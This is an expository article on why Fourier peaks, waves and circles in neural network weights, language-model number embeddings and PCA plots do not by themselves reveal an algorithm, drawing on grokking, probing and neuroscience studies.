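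Even a weak companion wave is enough to obscure the difference. If it were 30% as strong as the main wave, the size of the combined wave would vary between 0.30 and 0.72 as a − b changes, instead of between 0 and 1. Zhong and colleagues got a clean Pizza pattern because they isolated single circles, which removed the companion waves. So a good fit to a network's final scores doesn't identify its algorithm either.

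### One feature with several peaks

Harmonics can also make a single feature look like several. A square wave, which jumps between two levels, has harmonics at odd multiples of its basic frequency. The harmonic at three times that frequency has a third of the basic wave's amplitude and so a ninth of its power, and the harmonic at five times has a fifth of the amplitude, and so on.

With a prime modulus, these harmonics appear at unexpected frequencies. Suppose a neuron's weights for the numbers 0 to 112 form a square wave of frequency 35. The third harmonic has frequency 105, which folds back to 113 − 105 = 8. The fifth has frequency 175, which folds to 51. The spectrum then has a tall peak at 35 and smaller ones at 8 and 51, and a researcher could easily count three features instead of one. Neuroscientists face the same problem with brain rhythms that aren't sinusoidal.

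The opposite mistake is to dismiss a frequency the network needs as a by-product of another. Two of the five key frequencies in the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed are 14 and 42, and the network depends on both, even though 42 is 3 × 14. Among five frequencies picked at random from 56, there is about a 30% chance that one is three times another, after folding, by coincidence.

Phases are more informative than positions, because a harmonic's phase follows from the phase of its basic wave in every neuron. But phases still don't show whether the network uses the harmonic. For example, the doubled waves that Yip and colleagues found are tied to the main waves in this way, yet they change the scores.

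ReLU networks do produce harmonics. He and colleagues started each neuron with a single frequency and found that training with ReLU added small components at three and five times that frequency. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) describes a stronger effect in networks with one hidden layer of 256 ReLU neurons, trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 97. Most neurons had input weights close to square waves, with intermediate values only near sign changes.

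The match to a square wave is approximate. In the widest networks that Swaroop trained, the third harmonic had about 22% of the basic wave's amplitude and about 5% of its power. In a perfect square wave, it would have 33% of the amplitude and 11% of the power. The shape also seems to depend on the set-up, because cosines fitted the weights almost perfectly in the ReLU networks that He and colleagues trained with p = 23.

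Square waves may work slightly better than cosines with ReLU. Swaroop built networks with 64 ReLU neurons directly from formulas. They answered 44% of pairs correctly with square input waves and 37% with cosines. When the neurons squared their inputs instead of applying ReLU, cosines did better.

### Structure before generalisation

In Swaroop's neurons, the two input phases add up to the output phase, which is the condition Gromov found. Swaroop used this to test how early in training the algorithm's ingredients exist. The method keeps only each neuron's strongest frequency and three phases, then uses them to build a new network with ideal square waves as input weights and ideal cosines as output weights, all equally strong.

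The largest gap appeared in networks that never generalised. Swaroop replaced 30% of the training labels with wrong ones. The fully trained networks answered 0.40% of the held-out pairs correctly, less than the 1% expected from guessing. The networks rebuilt from their frequencies and phases averaged 95.8%.

These networks had finished training, so they don't show what exists before a network generalises. To study that stage, Swaroop took networks trained on correct labels when they first reached 99% accuracy on the training pairs. They got 0% of the held-out pairs right, while the rebuilt versions got 85.2%. Applying the same method to random weights gives about 1%, so the method doesn't supply the answers by itself.

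A spectrum would have shown little at that moment. Swaroop scores each neuron by dividing its largest amplitude by its average amplitude. The neurons averaged 2.6, within the range of 2 to 3 for random weights, compared with 14.4 at the end of training. The structure was in how the weak waves matched. In 16% of the neurons, the two sets of input weights and the output weights had the same strongest frequency, which would happen by chance in about one neuron in 2,300.

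Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The results show that suitable frequencies and phases are present, and that a researcher can read them out, before the network generalises, but not that the network is using them. The rebuilt network is different from the original, and Swaroop supplied part of the solution by assuming clean waves of equal strength. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases instead, accuracy at the same early moment was 55% rather than 85%.

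The method also revealed another case of similar spectra with different algorithms. Swaroop's tanh networks generalised well, unlike those of Wang and colleagues, with 99.6% accuracy on held-out pairs. Their frequencies stood out more clearly than those of the ReLU networks, with an average score of 17.0. But the rebuilt versions got only 0.8% right, about chance. In some tanh neurons the output phase equals the sum of the input phases, and in others it differs from the sum by half a turn. A power spectrum can't show this difference. Swaroop leaves the tanh algorithm for future work.

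### Do the accounts fit together?

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the Pizza network's MLP turns the angle w(a+b)/2 into w(a+b) by running it on every possible input. Yip and colleagues explained how it does so. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ computes ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], and its output weight for c is cos(wc + 2φ). The phases are spread around the circle, so the sum over neurons approximates an integral, much as the areas of thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

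$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos w(a+b-c)$$

In the network they studied most closely, the sum over neurons differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. They also derived a guaranteed limit on this error from the weights alone, without trying every input. That limit is much looser, between 48% and 70%, but an explanation that captured nothing about the neurons would not have produced a useful limit at all. The account doesn't cover all 151 networks they trained. In 100 of them, the input and output frequencies matched in all the neurons compared, and only 54 of those 100 had phases that met the test for even spacing.

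McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which finds a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it is 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it is 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists.

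A neuron can pick out a coset, the set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus, if its wave fits evenly into the modulus. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by 6. No wave fits a prime modulus this way, so the neuron instead responds, with varying strength, to the numbers near the crests of its wave. McCracken and colleagues call these numbers an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and a few together identify it. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 59, their formula implies that four random frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than 0.4 at least half the time.

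McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, using both constant and ordinary attention. In all of them, single waves closely fitted the first-layer neurons. If the input numbers are reordered so that a neuron's frequency becomes 1, neurons from the Clock, the Pizza and an MLP look alike. With modulus 66, the networks favoured frequencies that fit evenly, as the comparison with remainders predicts. The simplest networks learn every frequency, while transformers learn only a few. An MLP with trainable embeddings or an extra layer also learns only a few, though McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

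This is good evidence that the neurons in these networks respond to the same kind of pattern, but it doesn't make the Clock and the Pizza the same computation. McCracken and colleagues accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can produce the features. If a researcher removes all but one circle, the Pizza network fails on opposite pairs, while the Clock network's accuracy doesn't depend on the difference between the inputs. The central theorem of the shared description applies to any first-layer ReLU neuron whose weights follow single waves with matching phases, so a researcher can't tell how a network combines its inputs from the fact that it fits the description.

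A similar dispute concerns other kinds of group multiplication, operations that, like modular addition, combine two elements of a set into a third. One example is applying one rearrangement of a list after another. As McCracken and colleagues recount, Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed in 2023 that networks generalise the addition of angles by representing each element as a linear operation and composing the operations. In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues analysed networks trained on rearrangements under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. Wilson Wu and colleagues have since worked towards unifying the two explanations.

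McCracken and colleagues side with Stander and colleagues and conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate coset circuits for every group. Their own experiments cover only modular addition. For permutations, they rely on the disputed coset interpretation, and they leave the groups between these two extremes to future work.

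## Do peaks in a language model's number embeddings show that it has learned modular structure?

Waves are useful to a network trained only on modular addition, but language models train on ordinary text and their number embeddings have peaks too. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) computed the spectrum of the embeddings of 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, and found peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. These peaks might suggest that the model has learned modular structure. If it has, its embedding of 347 would record that the number is odd, leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 and ends in 7. The remainder of n after division by T is written n mod T, and the numbers that share a remainder form a residue class. For T = 10, each class contains the numbers with the same last digit.

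Fu and colleagues found these peaks, at periods 2, 5 and 10, in every language model they examined, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, including models such as Mamba that are not transformers. The peaks also appear in GloVe and FastText, older methods that assign each word a vector based on the words it occurs with. Even the counts of how often each number occurs in a body of text have the same peaks, with no model involved.

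The peaks probably arise because writers favour round numbers. A list of token counts that is higher at every multiple of ten has peaks at 1/10 and its harmonics, and a preference for multiples of five or for even numbers adds power at 1/5 or 1/2. Any model that predicts text has to learn how common each token is, so it could acquire the peaks without learning anything else about last digits.

### What the power at a period measures

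Fu and colleagues prove that power at a period and a readable remainder are different things. Suppose there are N numbers, T divides N, and we average the embeddings within each residue class. A wave whose frequency is a multiple of 1/T repeats every T numbers, so it has the same value for every member of a class. The Fourier sum for that wave therefore depends only on the class averages. Adding up all the harmonics gives an exact identity:

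$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2=\frac{\Phi_T}{N}$$

Here μ_r is the average embedding of class r, μ is the average of all the embeddings, and Φ_T is the total power at frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T−1)/T. The left side measures how far apart the class averages are. The power at the remaining nonzero frequencies measures how widely the members of each class scatter around their own average. A linear probe works only if, in at least some directions, the class averages are far apart compared with this scatter.

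According to the first part of the paper's Theorem 1, if Φ_T is zero, no linear probe can predict n mod T better than chance. This is true of logistic regression, which the researchers use, but not of every linear rule. Suppose three even numbers have embeddings −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers have 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, but the rule "negative means even" classifies four of the six numbers correctly. Logistic regression fitted to those six points would give both classes equal probability.

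The second part is that Φ_T can be as large as we like while no linear classifier does noticeably better than chance. The proof uses embeddings that consist of a single number. Write n as r + mT, where r is the remainder and m counts the complete blocks of T below n, and set

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm.$$

A controls the distance between classes and B the scatter within them. The paper's small example has 25 numbers, with T = 5 and A = 5. With B = 0.2, the multiples of five lie between 0 and 0.8, the numbers with remainder 1 lie between 5 and 5.8, and a linear classifier classifies every number correctly. With B = 11, the classes are mixed along the line, where the first six numbers are 0, 1, 2, 5, 3 and 6. The best linear classifier then gets 36% right, compared with 20% for guessing. Φ_5 is 1,250 in both cases, because B shifts every class average by the same amount.

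A peak also has to stand out from neighbouring frequencies, which the theorem doesn't require. In this construction, the power at each harmonic is (AT/B)² times the smooth curve formed by the other frequencies. The table shows the results for the numbers 0 to 999 with T = 10 and A = 5. Φ_10 is the same in every row.

| B | Peak height relative to surroundings | Best linear reader | Best reader of any kind |
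|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2.8 million | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100 | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 50 | 1 (no peak) | 10.9% | 100% |

With B = 50, e(n) is 5n, a straight line. The proof in the paper needs B above 45, where the peaks are at most 1.24 times as high as their surroundings, so strictly it is about power rather than visible peaks. The row with B = 5 shows that the conclusion also holds for tall peaks. In that row, 1 and 10 have the same embedding, as do many other pairs, so no method could reliably recover the last digit.

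### The same text in different networks

To test whether this happens in practice, Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. They then trained linear probes to predict n mod T from the embedding of n and tested them on numbers left out of the probes' training. Testing on held-out numbers is essential because each embedding has 1,024 entries, and a linear rule with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 numbers.

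The scores are values of Cohen's kappa, which corrects accuracy for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Kappa is 0% for a probe that guesses and 100% for a perfect one. For T = 10, a kappa of 85% means the probe gets about 87% of last digits right.

| | Φ₁₀ | κ for T = 2 | κ for T = 10 | Best ratio of between-class to within-class variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 33.8 | 96% | 85% | 23.3 |
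| Gated DeltaNet | 24.6 | 95% | 78% | 20.0 |
| LSTM | 337.4 | 9% | 2% | 0.29 |
| Token frequencies, no model | 94.0 | 4% | 3% | 0.05 |

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory. Its embeddings have ten times the transformer's power at period 10, but a linear probe can't read a number's last digit from them. The factor of ten means little by itself, since doubling every embedding would quadruple the power without making anything easier to read. However, the LSTM's peaks are also more prominent relative to the rest of its spectrum. The last column, which doesn't depend on scale, gives the variance of the class averages divided by the variance within classes, along the direction where this ratio is highest.

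Fu and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to very uneven scatter. Within its classes, the variance in the widest direction is 8,569 times that in the narrowest, compared with 122 times for the transformer. Uneven scatter allows a low score but doesn't guarantee it, because the class averages could still differ along a narrow direction, so the low ratio in the table explains the failure more directly. The token frequencies' failure is less surprising than the LSTM's. They give a linear classifier only one number per token, so it can only cut a line into ten intervals, while the LSTM has 1,024 entries per embedding.

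Fu and colleagues report that the LSTM improved when they added residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, as in a transformer. Kappa rose to 85% for T = 2 and 39% for T = 10, while the unevenness of the scatter fell from 8,569 to 1,048. Whether the LSTM had 12 layers or 4 did not matter. Reading one token at a time does not explain the LSTM's problem either, because Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network, also reads that way and does not have the problem.

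The training method accounts for part of the gap. The researchers trained the transformer in the table with a recent optimiser called Muon. With AdamW, the standard optimiser, which they used for the LSTM, the transformer scored 72% for T = 10. But Mamba-2, another recurrent design, scored lower with Muon (77%) than with AdamW (80%).

Last digits are readable in the large language models that people use. In eight released models, from 124 million to 671 billion parameters, kappa was above 98% for T = 2, 5 and 10. Inferring this from the peaks would have been correct for these models but wrong for the LSTM. Remainders can also be readable at periods outside the common peaks. DeepSeek-V3 scored 84% for T = 7 and 92% for T = 9, although most of the smaller models were close to chance on both.

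### What the text contributes

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and the optimiser fixed and changed either the training text or how much of it the model could use at once. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly identical in every version, but the probe scores differed.

| Change | κ for T = 10 |
|---|---|
| None (context of 1,024 tokens) | 85.4% |
| Each number can interact only within a group of up to eight numbers | 77.2% |
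| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Groups of up to two numbers | 53.0% |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7% |
| No interaction between numbers | 45.0% |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers swapped for those of other documents, in their original order | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random draw | Chance |

The random draws preserve how common each number is and destroy every other pattern involving numbers. The peaks remain, so differences in how common the numbers are can produce them alone. In ordinary training, the peaks may also have other sources. When the class averages differ because the model has learned about last digits, those differences must add power at the same harmonics, by the identity above.

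The model needs context for digits to be readable, and several kinds of context help. Even a single neighbouring token can be a clue to the last digit, since 21, 31 and 41 take the ending "st", while 22, 32 and 42 take "nd". Breaking the link between numbers and the words around them did more damage than preventing numbers from interacting with each other.

The difference also seems to affect later learning. When the researchers trained two of these models further on six-digit and nine-digit addition, the one first trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one first trained on text with random numbers. This is only weak evidence that the digit structure itself helps, because the first model had also learned everything else about numbers that can be learned from text.

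### Tokenizers and number bases

Peaks can arise without training on text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone, and found that the result depends on how the tokenizer splits numbers. The Llama 3 tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits. Adding two nine-digit numbers therefore involves modular addition, because each output group is the sum of two input groups, plus any carry, modulo 1000. Models trained on this task had sharp peaks and near-perfect kappa for T = 2, 5 and 10 with every optimiser tested.

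When both inputs and the sum fit into single tokens, the sum never exceeds 999 and nothing wraps around. In that case, the peaks varied with the optimiser and the random starting weights, and kappa stayed near chance. In six-digit addition, the models learned the usual peaks and remainders when the tokenizer split numbers into groups of three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. The second tokenizer has up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so each embedding gets far less training, which may have contributed to the failure.

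The periods also depend on the number base. After training on base-10 addition, probes could recover remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and base-15 training gave the same result for 3, 5 and 15. With base 16, the peaks appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes failed. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. A remainder modulo 10 splits into independent remainders modulo 2 and 5, and one modulo 15 splits into remainders modulo 3 and 5, but 16 is a power of a single prime, so a remainder modulo 16 can't be split this way.

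This explanation is incomplete. Whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether its inputs are odd or even, regardless of base, so period 2 would have been useful in base 16 too. The networks trained modulo 113, a prime, also learned frequencies that varied from run to run. A lack of separate factors may explain why models don't consistently learn the same set of periods, but not why the base-16 models did not make odd and even numbers distinguishable.

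### What a failed probe leaves open

An embedding can contain information even when a linear probe for it performs at chance. In the constructed example with B = 50, a linear probe gets 10.9% of last digits right, but dividing the embedding by 5 and taking the last digit of the result gets all of them right.

The transformer's scores illustrate the same point. Its kappa was 63.5% for T = 5 (71% accuracy) and 85.4% for T = 10 (87% accuracy). The last digit determines the remainder modulo 5, so a classifier that predicted the last digit and then reduced it modulo 5 would be right at least 87% of the time. The linear probe for T = 5 therefore understates what a slightly more complicated, nonlinear classifier could extract.

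Fu and colleagues also ran two kinds of nonlinear probe: an MLP with 64 hidden neurons, and a recursive feature machine, a method that learns which directions in the data matter for a prediction. They present these results as charts in an appendix and base their main conclusions on the linear probes. The contrast between the LSTM and the transformer is therefore best understood as a difference in what a linear probe can extract.

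The choice of probe matters just as much for reading a number's exact value. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) compared regression, which predicts one quantity that grows with the number, with a probe that matches each embedding against a set of waves. In most of the models, the wave probe identified held-out numbers almost perfectly, while regression did much worse. The wave probe scored zero on shuffled embeddings, so its built-in waves alone did not produce the result. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the comparison to numbers in ordinary sentences and to every layer of six models. The wave probe was not systematically worse than the alternatives in any of them.

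OLMo 2 32B was the exception among the models that Kadlčík and colleagues tested. Its embeddings have little wave structure and the wave probe did poorly on them, but the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong. Its later layers evidently extract the information needed for addition from those embeddings in some way that the probe does not capture.

### Which earlier findings the criticism affects

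Fu and colleagues write that several studies, including those by Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, "inspected Fourier spectra and concluded that models have learned modular structure". They are right to object to that inference, but they describe the two studies unfairly, since both also tested the effects of changing the model. Nanda and colleagues deleted frequencies and replaced neurons with formulas, and Zhou and colleagues filtered frequencies out of a model fine-tuned on addition and measured how its accuracy fell. All four researchers who wrote the 2024 Zhou paper also worked on the 2026 Fu paper, so they are partly criticizing their own work.

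The objection does apply where researchers had little evidence beyond a spectrum. Zhou and colleagues concluded that two other models, GPT-J and Phi-2, also use waves to add, mainly because their layers' outputs had sparse spectra and the models' errors were usually multiples of ten. This evidence is suggestive, but Fu and colleagues call a spectrum of this kind "a weak diagnostic".

### Digits or waves?

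Even when a probe can read the last digit, the peaks don't show whether the model stores it as a digit or as waves. Suppose one entry of the embedding is 1 for every number from 7 to 997 that ends in 7, and 0 for the rest. This entry stores the digit directly, yet it has five equal peaks, at 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10. The list with a 1 at every multiple of ten has the same peaks, and so would an entry for "last digit is 3", because shifting the 1s changes only the phases.

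Ten such entries, one for each last digit, can be rotated into ten waves of suitable amplitude: a constant, a cosine and sine pair at each of the frequencies 1/10 to 4/10, and an alternating pattern at 5/10. The two sets therefore have the same total power at each frequency and the same distances between embeddings, and a linear probe can extract the same information from either. To tell a digit code from a wave code, a researcher has to find out which directions the later layers treat separately.

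Peak heights can still rule out some codes. A single circle of period 10 would produce one peak, at period 10. A code that places all ten final digits equally far apart would produce five equal peaks, at periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. GPT-2-XL's embeddings match neither exactly, since they have prominent peaks at all of these periods except 10/3.

Levy and Geva (2024) give evidence for digits in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, starting from the mistakes that models make. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100, as if it had got one digit wrong. It was no worse at comparing two numbers that differed only in the units digit (94% correct) than two that differed only in the hundreds digit (92%). A model that relied on a slightly noisy record of each number's size should have done much worse on the first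 comparison.

They then trained a separate probe for each digit to map the residual stream to a point on a circle with ten positions. The probes correctly predicted all the digits of 91% of held-out numbers below about 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over the layers from the third onwards. The agreement is informative because Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 999, while Mistral has one token per digit. Accuracy was mostly below 20% for probes trained on digits in other bases, although base 5 did better, and below 1% for a probe that used a single circle for the whole number.

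The comparison between bases is good evidence that the models represent numbers digit by digit in base 10. It is weaker evidence that they store each digit as a circle, because a circular probe would also succeed on a plain digit code. The cosine and sine of a digit's angle are just weighted sums of that code's ten entries. The digit-by-digit description also covers more than the peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, which concern only the last digit. The tens digit repeats every 100 numbers and the hundreds digit every 1,000, so most of the power from these digits lies at lower frequencies.

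Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the digits by giving it prompts of the form "375 + 0 =". At layer 3, they reversed the part of the activation along one probe's two directions. This moves a digit to the opposite side of a circle of ten positions, so reversing the tens digit of 375 should make the model answer 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and an answer they counted as close about half the time. A random number would be exactly right 0.1% of the time, but it would count as close much more often. For the hundreds digit, almost one random number in five falls within 100 of the target.

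Levy and Geva also used a strong intervention, multiplying the reversed part by 19, the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They conclude that the circles have a causal role, but suggest that the model may also represent the same number in other ways or may pass some information on before layer 3.

The near misses could have a simpler cause, at least for the units digit. Adding 5 switches a digit between odd and even, but reversing the period-10 circle doesn't change a separate period-2 wave, which distinguishes odd digits from even ones. If the model also uses that wave, the edited activation combines the new digit's position on the circle with the old digit's parity, and the digit that best fits both is one away from the target.

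## Why do waves and circles appear where nothing oscillates?

The peaks in number embeddings can come from a regularity in text, because writers use round numbers more often than neighbouring ones. Waves can also appear in data where nothing recurs, if the items lie along a line or around a ring and the similarity of any two depends only on how far apart they are. Researchers have found such waves in brain recordings, genetic maps and the training of neural networks. The same mathematics explains why language models arrange the months in a circle.

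### Similarity that depends only on distance

In a simple example, 12 items sit on a ring, like the hours on a clock, and the similarity of two items is c(d), where d is the number of steps from one to the other. Counting the other way round gives the same similarity, so c(d) = c(12 − d). The similarities form a 12 × 12 table in which each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry wrapping around to the front. This table is a circulant matrix, and waves are always eigenvectors of such a matrix.

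To see why, take a wave that completes k cycles around the ring and multiply it by the table. The result for item m is

$$\sum_{n=0}^{11} c(n-m)\,e^{2\pi i kn/12} = e^{2\pi i km/12}\,\sum_{d=0}^{11} c(d)\,e^{2\pi i kd/12}.$$

The right-hand side comes from substituting d = n − m. Because the ring wraps around, d runs over the same 12 values whichever item we start from, so the sum on the right is the same for every m. The multiplication changes the size of the wave but not its shape, which is what defines an eigenvector. In the sum, the sines for d and 12 − d cancel, so the eigenvalue is

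$$\lambda_k = \sum_{d=0}^{11} c(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}.$$

The eigenvalues are thus the Fourier transform of the similarity rule. The waves with k and 12 − k cycles share an eigenvalue and combine into a cosine and a sine. Wang and colleagues used the same property of shifts to derive the waves in modular addition.

A researcher can compute principal components from a table of similarities. If the similarities are dot products between the items' vectors after the average vector has been subtracted, each eigenvector of the table gives the items' relative positions along one principal component, and its eigenvalue is proportional to the variance along that component. Subtracting the average removes the constant wave (k = 0) and leaves the others unchanged.

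Suppose the similarity between two items halves with each step between them, so it is 1 for an item with itself, 1/2 for neighbours, 1/4 for items two steps apart, and so on down to 1/64 for opposite items.

| Cycles around the ring (k) | Eigenvalue | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 2.95 | removed |
| 1 | 1.98, twice | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98, twice | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61, twice | 13% |
| 4 | 0.42, twice | 9% |
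| 5 | 0.36, twice | 8% |
| 6 (alternating) | 0.33 | 4% |

The items' positions along the first two principal components are the cosine and sine of one cycle, so plotting one against the other gives a circle. The third component adds a wave of two cycles. Since cos 2θ = cos²θ − sin²θ, this wave is highest at two opposite points of the circle and lowest at the two points halfway between them, which bends the circle into the rim of a saddle.

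Nothing in the halving rule oscillates. Any rule that depends only on distance around the ring produces the same set of waves, and the choice of rule affects only how strong each wave is. Slow waves are strongest here because neighbours are alike. In *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, Park (2024) derives the equivalent result for physics models whose parts sit on a regular grid of any dimension.

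On a line, the rows of the table do not wrap around, and items near the ends have neighbours on one side only. The eigenvectors are therefore only roughly waves, and they no longer come in pairs. Typically the first component runs from one end of the line to the other like half a cosine wave, and the second goes down and back up like a whole one. If the first is cos θ, the second is cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, so plotting the second against the first gives a parabola. This is a simple Lissajous curve, the figure you get by plotting one wave against another.

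### A random walk that looks organised

Movement in a random walk is unorganised because each step goes in a new random direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions and computed its principal components. The walk's position along each of the first few components followed a cosine so closely that the difference was mostly smaller than the width of the plotted line. Plots of one component against another were Lissajous curves.

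For a walk of n steps, the position along component k at step t is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{k}\cos\frac{\pi k t}{n},$$

and for long walks the component's share of the variance approaches 6/(π²k²). This gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

The cause is again that similarity depends only on distance along the walk. In 10,000 dimensions, random steps are almost exactly at right angles, so by Pythagoras' theorem the squared distance between two positions is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them, wherever they fall in the walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein prove their result by treating the walk's matrix as circulant, which is exact only for a walk that returns to its starting point. Such a walk would have whole waves in pairs. Their formula instead contains the half-waves of a walk whose ends do not meet, and the simulation confirms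 them.

The result affects how to interpret a common plot of training, which shows all of a network's weights at many moments along their first two principal components. Earlier work had found that these two components hold most of the variance. That doesn't show that training moves through only a few dimensions, because the first two components also hold 76% of the variance of a long random walk, which has no preferred direction.

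Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared a random walk with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, the plots strongly resembled those of a random walk, except that the first principal component held even more of the variance. They take this as a sign that the weights also drifted in a consistent direction for long stretches. This extra variance is the informative part of the plot, because any random walk would produce similar curves.

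In simulated walks with a weak pull towards a central point, 0.01% of the distance per step, the curves looked the same as without the pull. When the pull was 10%, a walk's position had little relation to where it had been a few dozen steps earlier, and the curves were unrecognisable. The waves therefore depend on how many steps a walk's positions stay similar for.

Some researchers think these curves can still carry information about development. In a comment on *the purposeful drunkard*, a LessWrong post, one reader agrees that many published interpretations of Lissajous curves are mistaken but argues that their turning points can be meaningful. In a plain random walk, the second component turns around halfway through the steps. The reader argues that if a process develops in stages, the first component tends to track progress through development, and the turning point tends to fall at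 the midpoint of that development, even when this is far from the midpoint in time. The reader reports seeing this in a few systems, but elsewhere in the discussion calls the general link to stages a conjecture with only a partial proof.

A turning point away from halfway is therefore worth investigating, but it may only reflect a change in the size of the updates. Networks often make larger updates early in training than later, and a random walk whose steps shrink over time also turns early, without passing through any stages. To show that a turning point marks a real stage, a researcher would need independent evidence that the network's behaviour changes there.

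### Phantom oscillations

In neuroscience, the same effect can make a brain area appear to have a rhythm when no neuron in it does. Maxwell Shinn named the problem in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023), which identifies smoothness and shifts in time or space as separate causes, both common in data.

Smoothness alone can produce waves, even in pure noise. As an example, we can take many recordings, each a ring of 12 random values, and replace every value with the average of itself and its two neighbours. None of the recordings has a rhythm, but the correlation between two values now depends on their distance. It is 2/3 for adjacent values, 1/3 for values two steps apart and zero beyond that. If we subtract each recording's own average, a cosine and a sine that complete one cycle around the ring account for 55% of the variance, according to the eigenvalue formula.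 Neuroscientists routinely smooth their recordings, and many signals, such as those in brain imaging, already change slowly.

Waves also appear in the principal components when many recordings contain the same pattern at different times. Konstantin (2012) demonstrated this on a personal blog with a list of 250 values, made of 50 random levels, each repeated five times. The simulation shifts each of 1,000 copies of the list by a random amount, wrapping the end around to the front. The principal components of the copies are sine and cosine waves, although the original list looks nothing like a wave. Because every shift is equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on the distance between them, so the covariance matrix is circulant.

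Small shifts work differently, and Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, explain how. Suppose that every neuron in a group responds with the same bell-shaped rise and fall z(t), but neuron i has its own strength a_i and responds early by a small time τ_i. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its value and its derivatives there, gives

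$$a_i\,z(t+\tau_i) \approx a_i\,z(t) + a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).$$

The neurons' activity is now a mixture of two patterns, the bell z and its slope z′. If the shifts are unrelated to the strengths, the slope appears as a separate principal component, although the neurons share only one signal. The slope of a bell curve rises above zero and then falls below it, like one cycle of a wave. Larger shifts add the second derivative, which crosses zero twice, and then higher derivatives with more crossings, so the components look like harmonics. The effect does not require large shifts. If the bell is Gaussian and the shifts have a standard deviation of 30% of its width, the slope component has about 4.5% as much variance as the main one.

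Kobak and colleagues saw this pattern in recordings of 832 neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and reported which was faster. The researchers used a variant of principal component analysis that separates activity related to the stimulus from activity related to the decision. The second and third decision components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. Because the neurons came from different recording sessions, Kobak and colleagues think small differences in timing between sessions probably produced the extra components.

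The expansion does not depend on what causes the shifts. If the neurons did respond one after another in every session, the components would look the same, but the delays would be a fact about the brain. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by recording the neurons simultaneously, but not by examining the components more closely.

Astronomers see the same effect in the radio pulses of spinning stars. *Characterizing the effects of pulse shape changes on pulsar timing precision* (2024) analyses pulses with several parts that vary in strength. If the parts stay in place, the number of significant principal components is one less than the number of parts. If a part also moves slightly from pulse to pulse, further components appear that resemble its first and higher derivatives, so the number of components overstates the number of things that vary independently.

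Population geneticists had a similar dispute. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues mapped principal components of human genetic variation across continents and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of particular migrations. In 2008, John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation* that such patterns arise generally when genetic similarity declines with geographical distance. The maps therefore cannot establish that the migrations happened, although they may have.

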